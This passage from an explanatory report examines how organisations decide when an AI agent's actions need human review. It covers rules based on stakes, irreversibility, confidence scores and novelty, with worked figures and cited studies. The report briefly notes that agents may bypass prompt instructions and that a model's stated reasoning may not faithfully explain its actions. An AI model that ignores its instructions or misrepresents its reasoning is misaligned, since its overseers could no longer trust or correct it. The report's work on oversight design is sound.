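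Courts and AI companies have written narrower rules. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify that a human would check any text that generative AI drafted for a filing. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy required a qualified professional to review advice in fields such as law and finance before it reached a consumer, so the requirement would not have applied to an agent that deals only with a wholesaler's suppliers. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 barred tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. It also barred automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit without human review.

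### Privacy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an assessment before personal data is used in a way that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use the data, must carry out the assessment and consult its data protection officer, if it has one (GDPR.eu, *Art. 35 GDPR Data protection impact assessment*).

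"High risk" is vague, so European regulators have published nine criteria:

- evaluating or scoring people
- automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- systematic monitoring
- sensitive or highly personal data
- large-scale processing
- matching or combining datasets
- data about vulnerable people, including employees
- innovative use of technology
- processing that can itself deny someone a right, a service or a contract

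As a rule of thumb, an organisation should carry out an assessment if it meets two of the criteria, though one can be enough. Meeting two doesn't always make an assessment necessary. A hospital's patient records call for one because they are sensitive, concern vulnerable people and cover many patients. An individual doctor's records are also sensitive and concern vulnerable people, but the regulators list them as an example that probably needs no assessment.

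The criterion on innovative technology adds a novelty trigger to a rule about stakes. The regulators included it because nobody may yet know how a new technology will affect people. They measure novelty against the general state of technological knowledge, not against the model's training data or the organisation's past cases. As invoice agents become common, the criterion may therefore stop applying even to a company that has never used one.

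If the wholesaler falls under the GDPR, its agent may well meet two criteria. The first is the use of highly personal data, because some suppliers are sole traders and the regulators include financial data that a thief could use for payment fraud in that category. The second is innovation, since the agent may count as innovative. A responsible official, such as the managing director, would then have to formally approve the assessment, according to the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026). The European Data Protection Board, the EU's joint body of data protection regulators, adopted the explainer for public consultation. A model could help draft the assessment but couldn't approve it.

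One assessment can cover a set of similar operations, and the controller has to revisit it when the risk changes. The assessment wouldn't stop the agent from emailing a sole trader's bank details to the wrong address. To prevent that, the wholesaler needs the email itself to trigger a review. IMDA's checkpoints are closer to this, since they include editing sensitive data and sending communications. Another option is to keep the data away from the agent. Terminal 3's payroll agent works with reference codes and never receives employees' salaries or bank details, so it can't leak them.

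Part of the European rule may soon change. The regulators' form, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), turns the criteria into tick-boxes and leaves a space for cases on national lists. Lexgo reports that the European Commission has proposed replacing those lists with a single EU-wide list. The member states agreed on their position on the wider package in October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations between the EU institutions come next.

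### Production systems

Many software teams require a second engineer to approve a change before it reaches customers. Two companies in IMDA's case studies have extended this practice to agents in different ways.

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, sorts IT requests into tiers by scoring each type on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests are low-severity and reversible, such as password resets. The agent handles these with the user's confirmation, and a reviewer later audits some of them. Another 30%, such as fixes to how two systems exchange data, need an engineer's approval before anything runs. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

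The Chinese technology company Tencent is more permissive with its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent may read files freely but needs an engineer's approval to edit them, run commands or make network requests. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval for a command can be permanent within a project. CodeBuddy requires new approval if someone adds to an approved command, for example if a command that used to download documentation now also writes an unexpected file.

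CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, but if the explanation comes from the agent that wrote the command, an engineer who reads only the explanation isn't reviewing the command independently. IMDA itself warns that a model's stated reasoning may not explain its actions faithfully.

Dayos's rule would keep the wholesaler's agent from deploying new payment code, while Tencent's would allow it once an engineer agreed. Both rely on people to review high-stakes changes in advance. Some coding tools, including Claude Code and Codex, now let a model make part of these decisions. IMDA suggests using agents to monitor other agents, but only as a complement to human oversight.

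### Irreversibility

An action that can't be undone is worth reviewing beforehand because an error can't be corrected afterwards. IMDA contrasts an agent that books meetings, which it can rebook, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Some changes are easy to reverse on a computer but not outside it. The agent can delete an order from the wholesaler's records in a second, but the supplier may already have a binding contract.

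Being able to undo an error lowers the stakes only if someone notices it in time. Let $u$ be the probability of that, $R$ the cost of undoing the error, and $L$ the loss if nobody does. Each error then costs on average

$$uR + (1-u)L.$$

Suppose a wrong account number in a supplier's record costs $20 to correct, or $5,000 if a payment goes out first. If staff notice half of these errors in time, the average cost is $2,510. If nobody checks changed records, $u$ is zero, and the error costs as much as one in an irreversible payment. Dayos's audits make it more likely that someone notices errors in its automated tier. An audit of supplier records would have to happen before the next payment run.

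Irreversibility is also a poor measure of the size of a loss. A $4 payment to a thief may be impossible to recover, but it hardly justifies a review that costs $2.

### Six actions under four rules

The table applies four invented rules to the wholesaler's agent. A fixed list requires review of new suppliers, changes to bank details and changes to the payment code. A money limit requires review of payments above $5,000. An irreversibility rule requires review of every payment and every outgoing email. A points score rates each action from 0 to 2 on how much harm it could do, how hard it is to undo and how unfamiliar it is, and requires review if the total is 3 or more.

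| Action | Fixed list | Money limit | Irreversibility | Points score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Harlow Packaging's usual $180,000 bill | No | Review | Review | Review (2+1+0) |
| Pay $300 to an unknown haulier | Review | No | Review | Review (0+2+2) |
| Change Harlow's account number in the records | Review | No | No | Review (2+0+1) |
| Email a sole trader's bank details to a new address | No | No | Review | Review (2+2+1) |
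| Change the payment system's code | Review | No | No | Review (2+1+1) |
| Answer a question about parking | No | No | Review | No (0+2+0) |

The money limit requires review only for the Harlow bill. The irreversibility rule requires a clerk to review the parking email but not the new account number, which could send every later payment meant for Harlow to the wrong account. The points score gives sensible answers here partly because its points suit these examples. If an employee considered changes of account number routine and gave 0 for unfamiliarity, the total would drop to 2 and the change would not be reviewed. Counting the GDPR criteria is also a points score, in which monitoring people and combining two datasets count equally.

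Two-person approval can be added to any of these rules. Suppose two clerks check the $180,000 bill, and each catches 60% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If the bill has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the second clerk prevents an expected loss of about $43, at a cost of roughly $4 in time and false alarms. For a $300 invoice, the same calculation gives a benefit of 7 cents. If the second clerk signs whatever the first has signed, the detection rate stays at 60%, so the AI Act's requirement that two people verify a match "separately" is important.

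### For and against fixed categories

A fixed category makes review predictable. The wholesaler's staff know that a person must approve every new account number, and suppliers can plan for the delay. An auditor can compare the list of changed accounts with the list of approvals and find any that are missing. The rule also works when the model is wrong but its confidence score is high, because a person must still approve the change even if the agent gives a 99% probability that a thief's bank details belong to the supplier.

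Software can require review for a category of actions whether or not the agent follows its instructions. IMDA prefers this to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget". But the advantage depends on who or what assigns the category. Payment software can read an amount or detect a changed account number. Deciding whether an email accepts new contract terms takes judgement, and if the agent decides, an email it misreads can go unreviewed. Dayos's agent reads each request and decides how urgent and complex it is, so part of that company's rule also depends on the model.

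Fixed categories are often too broad. Under the irreversibility rule in the table, a clerk must review even the parking email, and a clerk who has approved 200 harmless emails may not read the next one closely. Requiring review for fewer actions saves time, but someone must then predict which actions are harmless.

Nobody can list every harmful action in advance, either. IMDA suggests refusing by default when an agent attempts a new action for which no approval policy exists. This covers much of what a list would miss, but it causes more interruptions whenever the work changes. It also doesn't help when every step is familiar. For example, the rules might allow an agent to copy suppliers' bank details into a shared folder and later to give an outside contractor access to that folder. Each step passes on its own, as the thief's four invoices did, and only a rule that applies to the steps together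 would catch the disclosure.

Organisations can at least check whether a rule operates as written. The EDPB explainer asks them to label each safeguard as planned, partially implemented or implemented, and to use "implemented" only when there is evidence that the safeguard works in the live system. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. If the wholesaler's clerk approves 99% of payments within five seconds, the clerk may not be reading them, or the agent may be right 99% of the time. To tell the difference, the company would have to find out which approved payments were wrong.

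## Tests of confidence as a sign of error

Unlike a rule based on stakes, a confidence trigger depends on how well its scores predict errors. Researchers have tested several kinds of score on cases with known answers. Most of the 2026 tests use models as judges or classifiers that choose between a few fixed answers, a task more like matching an invoice to a supplier than writing payment code.

### Ways to compute a confidence score

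A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is a single token, such as "yes", its probability can serve as the confidence score, as can the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. These scores work less well for long answers, because the model may divide its probability among several wordings of the same answer.

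In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that the probabilities large models assigned to answers were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Customers can't repeat that test on many current models because it requires token probabilities. According to Hsiao's *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Anthropic's Claude has never returned them, Google's Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returns them only in some configurations.

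Any model can state its confidence as a percentage if the prompt asks for it. Older models tended to state high, round numbers whether or not their answers were right, but the wording of the prompt also affects stated confidence. Hsiao had ten models judge whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources. Telling a model that it had been overconfident in past evaluations reduced the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy by about four percentage points on average.

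Another method is to ask the same model several times and measure how much its answers vary. Suppose the wholesaler's agent reads a smudged total ten times and gets $1,840 seven times, $7,840 twice and $1,340 once. The entropy of these answers, a measure of how spread out they are, is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = -(0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.16.$$

Ten identical readings would give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones 3.32. The software has to group answers by meaning before it calculates entropy. If four of the seven matching readings were "$1,840.00" and three were "1840 dollars", counting them as different answers would raise the entropy to 1.85 and make the agent look less certain than it is. Farquhar and colleagues introduced a version of this method for free text, called semantic entropy, and tested it in *Nature* in 2024. Semantic entropy groups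 two answers together if each implies the other.

The same formula works for a panel of different models, with each model's answer as a vote. Panels and repeated samples both multiply the cost of an answer. The remaining method is to train a separate predictor on past outputs that someone has marked right or wrong. The predictor can use any of the other scores as inputs, but the organisation has to check a few hundred or a few thousand outputs before training it.

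### Measuring how well a score finds errors

Suppose the agent scores ten invoices 99%, 98%, 97% and so on down to 90%, and the invoices scored 92% and 90% are wrong. Three measures describe how good these scores are.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a lower score than a randomly chosen right one. The two wrong invoices and eight right ones in the example form 16 such pairs, and the wrong invoice has the lower score in 15 of them. The AUROC is therefore 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

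Calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, usually computed over groups of outputs with similar scores. The ten invoices have an average score of 94.5%, and 80% of them are right, so treating them as one group gives a calibration error of 14.5 percentage points.

An accepted-error curve plots the error rate among accepted outputs as the company accepts more of them, starting with those that have the highest confidence. Here the error rate is zero for the first seven invoices, 12.5% for the first eight and 20% for all ten.

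These scores rank the invoices almost perfectly, yet a rule that escalates everything below 90% would send none of them to review. A threshold of 93% would catch both errors with one false alarm. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show where to put the threshold. The company needs checked cases from its own work to decide that.

The AUROC also does not depend on how common errors are. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of wrong invoices and 10% of correct ones. If 40 of 400 invoices are wrong, the clerk finds 32 errors among 68 flagged invoices. If only 4 are wrong, the clerk finds about 3 among 43, although the AUROC is the same.

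### A predictor for content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained predictors for nine models from 2024 and 2025 that checked online content against moderation rules. Each model answered with a single digit meaning yes, no, not enough evidence or unclear rule. The predictors used the token probabilities of that answer, the model's stated confidence and whether the model had chosen one of the two inconclusive answers. The researchers then used a validation set to choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost.

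On a set of 1,680 English texts, the predictor ranked errors better than token probabilities alone did for all seven models with results. The gain was large for GPT-4o mini, from an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93, and negligible for GPT-4o. The table shows what the published scores imply for GPT-4o mini on 900 test cases, of which it got 150 wrong.

| Rule | Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Errors missed | Total cost |
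|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 150 | $127 |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 331 | 117 | 33 | $207 |
| Trained predictor | 148 | 105 | 45 | $118 |

The costs assume that a review costs 64% as much as a missed error, as in the study, so review saves money only if more than 64% of the reviewed cases are wrong. With the predictor, 71% were wrong. With the token rule, only 35% were, so it lost money even though its score had a respectable AUROC of 0.84. Bachar and colleagues report much lower costs, $132 for the token rule and $38 for the predictor, because their formula subtracts the loss from each caught error twice. When that loss is subtracted once, the predictor saves only $9 compared with no review. If a missed error cost $10 instead of 85 cents and the thresholds stayed the same, the token rule would cost slightly less than the predictor because it catches 12 more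 errors.

The predictor did less well on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-4o mini but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each video test contained only 45 errors, so these figures are rough.

Token probabilities were the most useful input for most of the models on the text set, but that may not hold for newer models. Hsiao compared token probabilities with stated confidence on OpenAI models that return both, using summaries whose quality is partly a matter of opinion. From the GPT-5 generation on, stated confidence was less affected by how subjective the question was. Bachar and colleagues also found that asking a model to reason step by step before answering made it more confident and worsened its calibration.

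### Sending unsure verdicts to a stronger judge

In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a confident verdict stands and an uncertain one goes to a stronger model. The first judge was Jev, the model that returns decisions without writing text, and the reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the main test, Jev chose the better of two answers, judging each pair in both orders. Its confidence score was the probability of its choice, averaged over the two orders. If the score was below 90%, GPT-6 judged the pair without seeing Jev's verdict. The researchers set this threshold using 96 pairs with known answers.

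The rule escalated 31.5% of 1,610 new pairs, including 85% of those Jev got wrong. The final verdicts were right 93.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for Jev alone and 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and the fees were 41% of those for GPT-6 alone. The saving varied with the type of question, because the rule escalated 25% of pairs on RewardBench, a benchmark of mostly everyday questions, and 65% on JudgeBench, which tests harder problems in maths, code and logic.

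A low confidence score is useful only if whoever reviews the case next can do better. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026), in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, had GPT-5.4 mini choose studies for medical reviews. Whenever it hedged or reported less than high confidence, they showed it another classifier's assessment and asked it to reconsider. They did this for 22% of the records, and the model never changed its decision.

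Thresholds also transfer badly from one setting to another. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviewer, they got a threshold of 70% from the same 96 pairs. Accuracy was 0.8 points higher on RewardBench than when GPT-5.6 was used for everything, but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 pairs. Even a small change in how the score is computed can require a new threshold. In a test with four candidate answers, averaging Jev's probabilities over four orderings of the answers raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.85 but also raised calibration error from 4.6 to 10.6 points.

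Li and colleagues recommend setting a separate threshold for each kind of work, using about 100 checked cases and allowing for sampling error. In their simulations, a threshold that merely looked good enough on the sample lost more than two points of accuracy 40% to 50% of the time. Allowing for sampling error cut that to about 5%, and separate thresholds for the two benchmarks cut it to below 1%.

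They then tried this procedure live on 570 pairs from two new sets of problems. Jev alone was right 76.1% of the time and GPT-6 90.2%. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the fees. When the first judge is weak, a well-chosen threshold preserves accuracy but loses most of the savings.

### Disagreement within a panel

A panel's vote can mislead when its members share a weakness. If all five models on a panel choose the same answer, the entropy of their votes is zero whether that answer is right or wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, try to find such errors with a score called SCUR, which combines up to three warning signs:

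- the panel as a whole has no clear preference
- a model's confidence differs from what the other models' answers would predict
- the answers change when the two options swap places or the instructions change slightly

The third sign exposed one error on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers. Every judge preferred the wrong answer, but their preferences were extremely sensitive to the order of the options.

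Ba and colleagues tested SCUR on five benchmarks, with panels of 5 to 17 models. On average, the majority vote was wrong on 27% of items. It was wrong on 15% of the half that SCUR rated safest, compared with 17% for the best of the simpler scores. SCUR's advantage was clearer when they compared only items on which the same models had cast the same votes. Vote entropy can't distinguish these items, so its AUROC was 0.5, while SCUR's was 0.69. SCUR can help choose which unanimous verdicts to audit, but many unanimous errors would still look safe. It also needs token probabilities, so it can't use models that don't provide them.

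Stanford radiologists and engineers used a panel of five models to monitor a commercial medical AI product whose workings they couldn't inspect. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained the five models to detect bleeding in the brain and compared their answers with the product's on 2,919 CT scans.

| Panel's agreement with the detector | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share wrong |
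|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports that the monitor failed in 4% of cases. But those 138 scans, where the panel fully agreed with the detector's wrong answer, make up 23% of the detector's 592 errors. Most showed very faint bleeding, or something that looked like bleeding but wasn't. Reviewing every scan with any disagreement would have covered the other 77% of errors, but it would have meant rereading 45% of all scans.

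The researchers therefore flagged fewer scans, and the benefit depended on how common bleeding was. For scans that the detector classified as clear, the flags could improve accuracy by 3.4% if 30% of patients had a bleed, with false alarms on 1.1% of scans. If only 5% had a bleed, the possible improvement fell to 0.4% and false alarms rose to 1.4%. These gains depend on a radiologist correcting the flagged errors, which the study didn't test.

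### Confident errors

A confidence trigger misses errors that have high confidence scores. Li and colleagues counted how many of each judge's errors came with a confidence of 90% or more.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

A trigger set at 90% confidence would miss about two thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on JudgeBench. GPT-6 made far fewer errors there than Jev, and only 2% of its confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 6.5% of Jev's. But GPT-6 was more likely than Jev to be confident when it was wrong.

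Newer models aren't always better calibrated. In Hsiao's test, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 8.0 points with the basic prompt, and GPT-5.4, released in 2026, had 12.7. With a prompt that warned against overconfidence and asked the model to argue both sides, GPT-4o's error fell to 4.1 points and GPT-5.4's to 9.1. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an error of 8.1 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 11.2.

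A confidence score can stay high despite an error if it measures only how accurately the agent handled its input. If a thief emails false bank details for Harlow Packaging and the agent copies the account number correctly, a confidence of 99% may be accurate for the copying, even though the details are false. Taking more samples won't reveal the error, because every sample is based on the same email, and neither will a panel that has no other source.

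A missing requirement has the same effect. Suppose Harlow gives a 2% discount for payment within ten days, but nobody has told the agent to claim discounts. The agent pays the full amount with high confidence because it has followed the instructions it was given. The "unclear rule" answer in the moderation study lets a model report only the gaps it detects, so it can't be relied on to reveal a rule the model was never given.

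In a third kind of error, every sample relies on the same mistaken assumption. A Lithuanian haulier might write a due date as 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April. If the agent reads the month first, it will get 4 March ten times out of ten, and the entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues said that semantic entropy is meant to detect answers that vary arbitrarily, not errors that a model makes consistently because of its training.

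Different models can also make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors in grading essays, dialogues and other texts with three language models' grades for the same texts. The language models' verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent. Part of the overlap may come from debatable grades, since human raters disagreed on most of these cases, but the pattern also appeared where the raters were unanimous.

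Models can be highly confident even when they lack nearly all the useful information. Li and colleagues asked three models whether 200 chatbot responses contained invented facts, without giving them anything to check the responses against. The models agreed with the human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, close to chance, but their average confidence was between 91% and 96%. Jev's AUROC was 0.498, where 0.5 is chance, so no threshold would have helped. Confidence may be similarly unreliable on subjects unlike those in a model's training data.

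### Where confidence still saves work

Confidence is still useful when each error costs little, because a company then doesn't need to catch every one. Suppose the agent's scores worked as well on the wholesaler's invoices as Jev's did on the 1,610 pairs. On a day with 20 wrong invoices out of 400, the trigger would send 126 to the clerk, including 17 of the wrong ones. The other 274 would contain 3 errors, an error rate of 1.1%.

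Under the cost rule, the break-even error rate for the clerk who catches 60% of errors is 3.3% if an error costs $200. The error rate is well above that among the 126 flagged invoices and well below it among the other 274, so the trigger saves more than two thirds of the clerk's work and the company is right to accept the three errors. If an error costs $5,000, the break-even rate is 0.13%, and the clerk should check all 400.

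A second model would add little on the confident cases. Across 4,850 judgments in the study by Li and colleagues, Jev was at least 90% confident on 3,744. It was right on 94.7% of these, and GPT-6 on 94.4%. GPT-6 did better on the remaining 1,106, where it was right 75.0% of the time and Jev 67.7%. To catch the confident errors, the company would need a reviewer with different information, such as a clerk who phones Harlow Packaging about the new account number.

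## Tests of novelty as a sign of error

A model can be highly confident about subjects it usually gets wrong. An organisation may therefore want to trigger review based on how unfamiliar the work is, whatever the confidence score. To do this, it has to decide what to compare the work with and how to measure the difference.

### Three meanings of "unfamiliar"

An input can be unlike the model's training data, such as payment code in an old in-house language.

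The right answer can also depend on something that happened after training ended, such as a change in sales tax. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the resulting errors into stale recall, where the model repeats an answer that used to be true, and confabulation, where it makes one up. A stale tax rate may be harder to spot than an invented one, because it matches last year's invoices.

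Finally, the work can be new to the organisation, as with a first payment to a supplier, a codebase the agent has never worked in, or a type of task nobody has checked before.

### Ways to measure unfamiliarity

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, its internal representation, in which similar texts usually end up close together. A detector can measure how far a new input lies from known examples. A common choice is the cosine distance between two lists $x$ and $y$:

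$$d(x,y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes this simple detector as highly effective for language models.

Another measure is how improbable the model finds the input itself. Perplexity expresses this as

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right),$$

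where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. *TailNLG* (2026) found higher perplexity for obscure subjects, such as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel, than for well-known ones, such as London. But perplexity also rises with any string that is hard to predict, and a routine invoice is full of account and reference numbers.

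An organisation can also search its documents and treat a failed search as a warning, but a search engine nearly always returns something. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, matched 300 scientific claims to 5,183 abstracts, then removed part of the collection so that some claims had no relevant abstract left. The gap between the two best match scores was a good guide to whether the top result was right, with an AUROC of 0.84. It was a weaker guide to whether any relevant abstract remained, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70, compared with 0.70 to 0.74 for a better signal. Subtracting one score from the other cancels whatever they have in common, including how well the collection as a whole fits the question. A threshold that works for checking whether a search found the right supplier may therefore fail to show that the supplier is missing from the records.

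The simplest measure is a count of past cases that someone has checked. If $n$ checked cases contain no errors, the highest error rate $p$ that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For the clerk who catches 60% of errors, review stops being worthwhile below an error rate of 3.3% if an error costs $200. About 90 error-free cases would show that the rate is that low. If an error costs $5,000, showing that review isn't worthwhile would take about 2,250 cases, or nearly 190 years of monthly invoices from one supplier. The wholesaler would have to pool invoices from similar suppliers, and the result would then depend on whether the suppliers really are similar. When cases are rare, collecting enough of them may be impossible. Jiang and colleagues estimate that guaranteeing 80% accuracy on a tenth of very rare diagnoses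 would take about 26,600 cases of such diseases, and their collection contains 4,780.

| Measure | Compares the input with | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance inside the generator | A chosen set of examples | The developer, or users of models with downloadable weights |
| Distance from a separate embedding model, which only turns text into numbers | The organisation's own past cases | Any user |
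| Perplexity | The patterns the model learned in training | Users whose model returns probabilities for the input |
| Search for a source | A document collection | Any user with a suitable collection |
| Date of the event | The developer's stated training cutoff | Any user |
| Count of checked cases | The organisation's own record | Any user who keeps one |

### Early detectors

Out-of-distribution detection means identifying unfamiliar inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes a standard starting point. The method uses the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the highest probability is low, the detector treats the input as likely misclassified or unfamiliar.

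This worked well when unfamiliar inputs were clearly different. With a classifier trained on handwritten digits, the baseline distinguished digits from other handwritten characters with an AUROC of 0.96. It did much worse on slightly unfamiliar inputs. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets and 0.61 on blogs, where the tagger's average probability was 93%. Individual probabilities could also mislead, since the digit classifier gave random noise an average probability of 91%.

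Later work has questioned whether such detectors measure novelty at all. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector scored 0.54, barely above chance, because the classifier's training had not required it to tell dogs from cats. Language models learn from far more varied material, so they may not have this weakness.

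*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested novelty scores inside small language models, using ordinary messages as the reference. One score separated spam from normal texts with an AUROC of 0.92, but this fell to 0.53 among messages of similar length, so the score had mostly reflected length. A second score, based on distance, ranked hateful posts as less unusual than ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.44. The hateful posts clustered tightly away from the centre of the ordinary posts, which were so scattered that many lay farther out. The same distance score worked on spam, so an organisation would have to test a detector on its own material before relying on it.

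### Accuracy and confidence on rare subjects

Some of the clearest figures come from medicine, because specialist knowledge is rare in general text and the answers are known. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five large models 200 questions from a US medical licensing exam set and 200 specialist questions, and asked the models how certain they were of each answer.

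| Model | Right, licensing exam | Right, specialist | AUROC of confidence, exam | AUROC of confidence, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 57.5% | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 45.0% | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 31.0% | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 41.0% | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 30.5% | 0.46 | 0.49 |

For the first three models, confidence scores identified errors well on the exam but hardly at all on the specialist questions. For the other two, they were no use on either set, although DeepSeek's exam figure is rough because the model made only eight errors there. In a longer test on an older model, She and colleagues tried five kinds of confidence score and five corrections, and none ranked the specialist answers usefully. When they sampled several answers to the same question, the model often repeated the same wrong one.

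The specialist questions were also harder and had ten options instead of four, so the drop doesn't measure rarity alone. The rare-disease study by Jiang and colleagues isolates rarity better, because in every case the system had to name the disease from a list of the patient's symptoms. Seven of eight small models were right on 33% to 41% of diseases that affect at least one person in 100,000. On rarer diseases, none of the eight exceeded 4.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, fell from about 50% to 22%. A search tool that compared symptoms with published disease profiles fell only from 31% to 26%, which suggests that the rarer cases were not much harder in themselves. But that comparison is unreliable, because the profiles and the patient records partly come from the same sources, and the tool scored as low as 5% on a stricter test.

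At such low accuracy, even perfect confidence scores would be of limited help. If a model is right on a share $p$ of cases and a doctor accepts its most confident share $c$, the accuracy of the accepted answers cannot exceed

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right).$$

With $p$ at 4.6% and $c$ at 10%, at least 54% of the accepted diagnoses would be wrong. At DeepSeek's 22%, all of them could be correct, but only if its confidence picked out the cases it had diagnosed correctly.

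Calibration usually suffers too, because accuracy drops without a matching drop in confidence. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested language models that recommended Amazon products. When users' target products were obscure rather than popular, the share of recommendations that existed in the catalogue was 28% instead of 52% for a Mistral model, and 40% instead of 50% for Claude. Average confidence barely changed. Some shifts are milder. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted a correction on maths problems in one group of languages and tested it on another group. The calibration error was 8 points, compared with 14 for token probabilities.

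Larger models and more training data tend to improve both accuracy and calibration on shifted data, according to earlier research that *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews. But they are unlikely to eliminate rare cases. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains that rare things are so numerous that a bigger training set always adds new ones that appear only once.

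### Events after training

A model's stated training cutoff can be an unreliable novelty trigger, although it looks like the easiest to apply. An organisation using it would review every answer that depends on anything after that date, but the model's knowledge may become unreliable earlier. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested stated cutoffs with 2,226 facts about US inflation, share prices, interest rates and similar topics, in multiple-choice form and without web search. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. A trigger set at the stated cutoff would have missed two and a half years for which the model was guessing. Monthly figures are probably harder to retain than major news, so the gap may be smaller on other subjects.

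Asking the model whether it knows the answer was no more reliable. Llama kept labelling facts as known for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. GPT-5 erred in the other direction, answering correctly on 61% of the facts it labelled as unknown, where guessing would have given about 27%. If a company had sent all of those answers for review, most of the review effort would have gone to correct ones.

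Models also differ in how often they decline to answer. For questions about events after each model's apparent knowledge cutoff, *LLMLagBench* (2025) recorded refusal rates from 13% for a small Gemma model to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using refusals to trigger review can work with Gemini 2.5 Flash but would miss most cases with the Gemma model.

### The consultants' experiment

People may not recognise a task that is beyond the model either. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), using GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. For 373 of them, the main task was to advise a fictional chief executive on which brand had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. The researchers and BCG had repeatedly tested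 the task to make sure GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance.

Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who also took a short course on prompting. The difference between the two AI groups may be due to chance. Together, the two groups were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than consultants without AI. They were also faster, by 18% without the course and 30% with it. The other 385 consultants worked on product ideas and marketing texts, which suited GPT-4, and AI improved both speed and quality.

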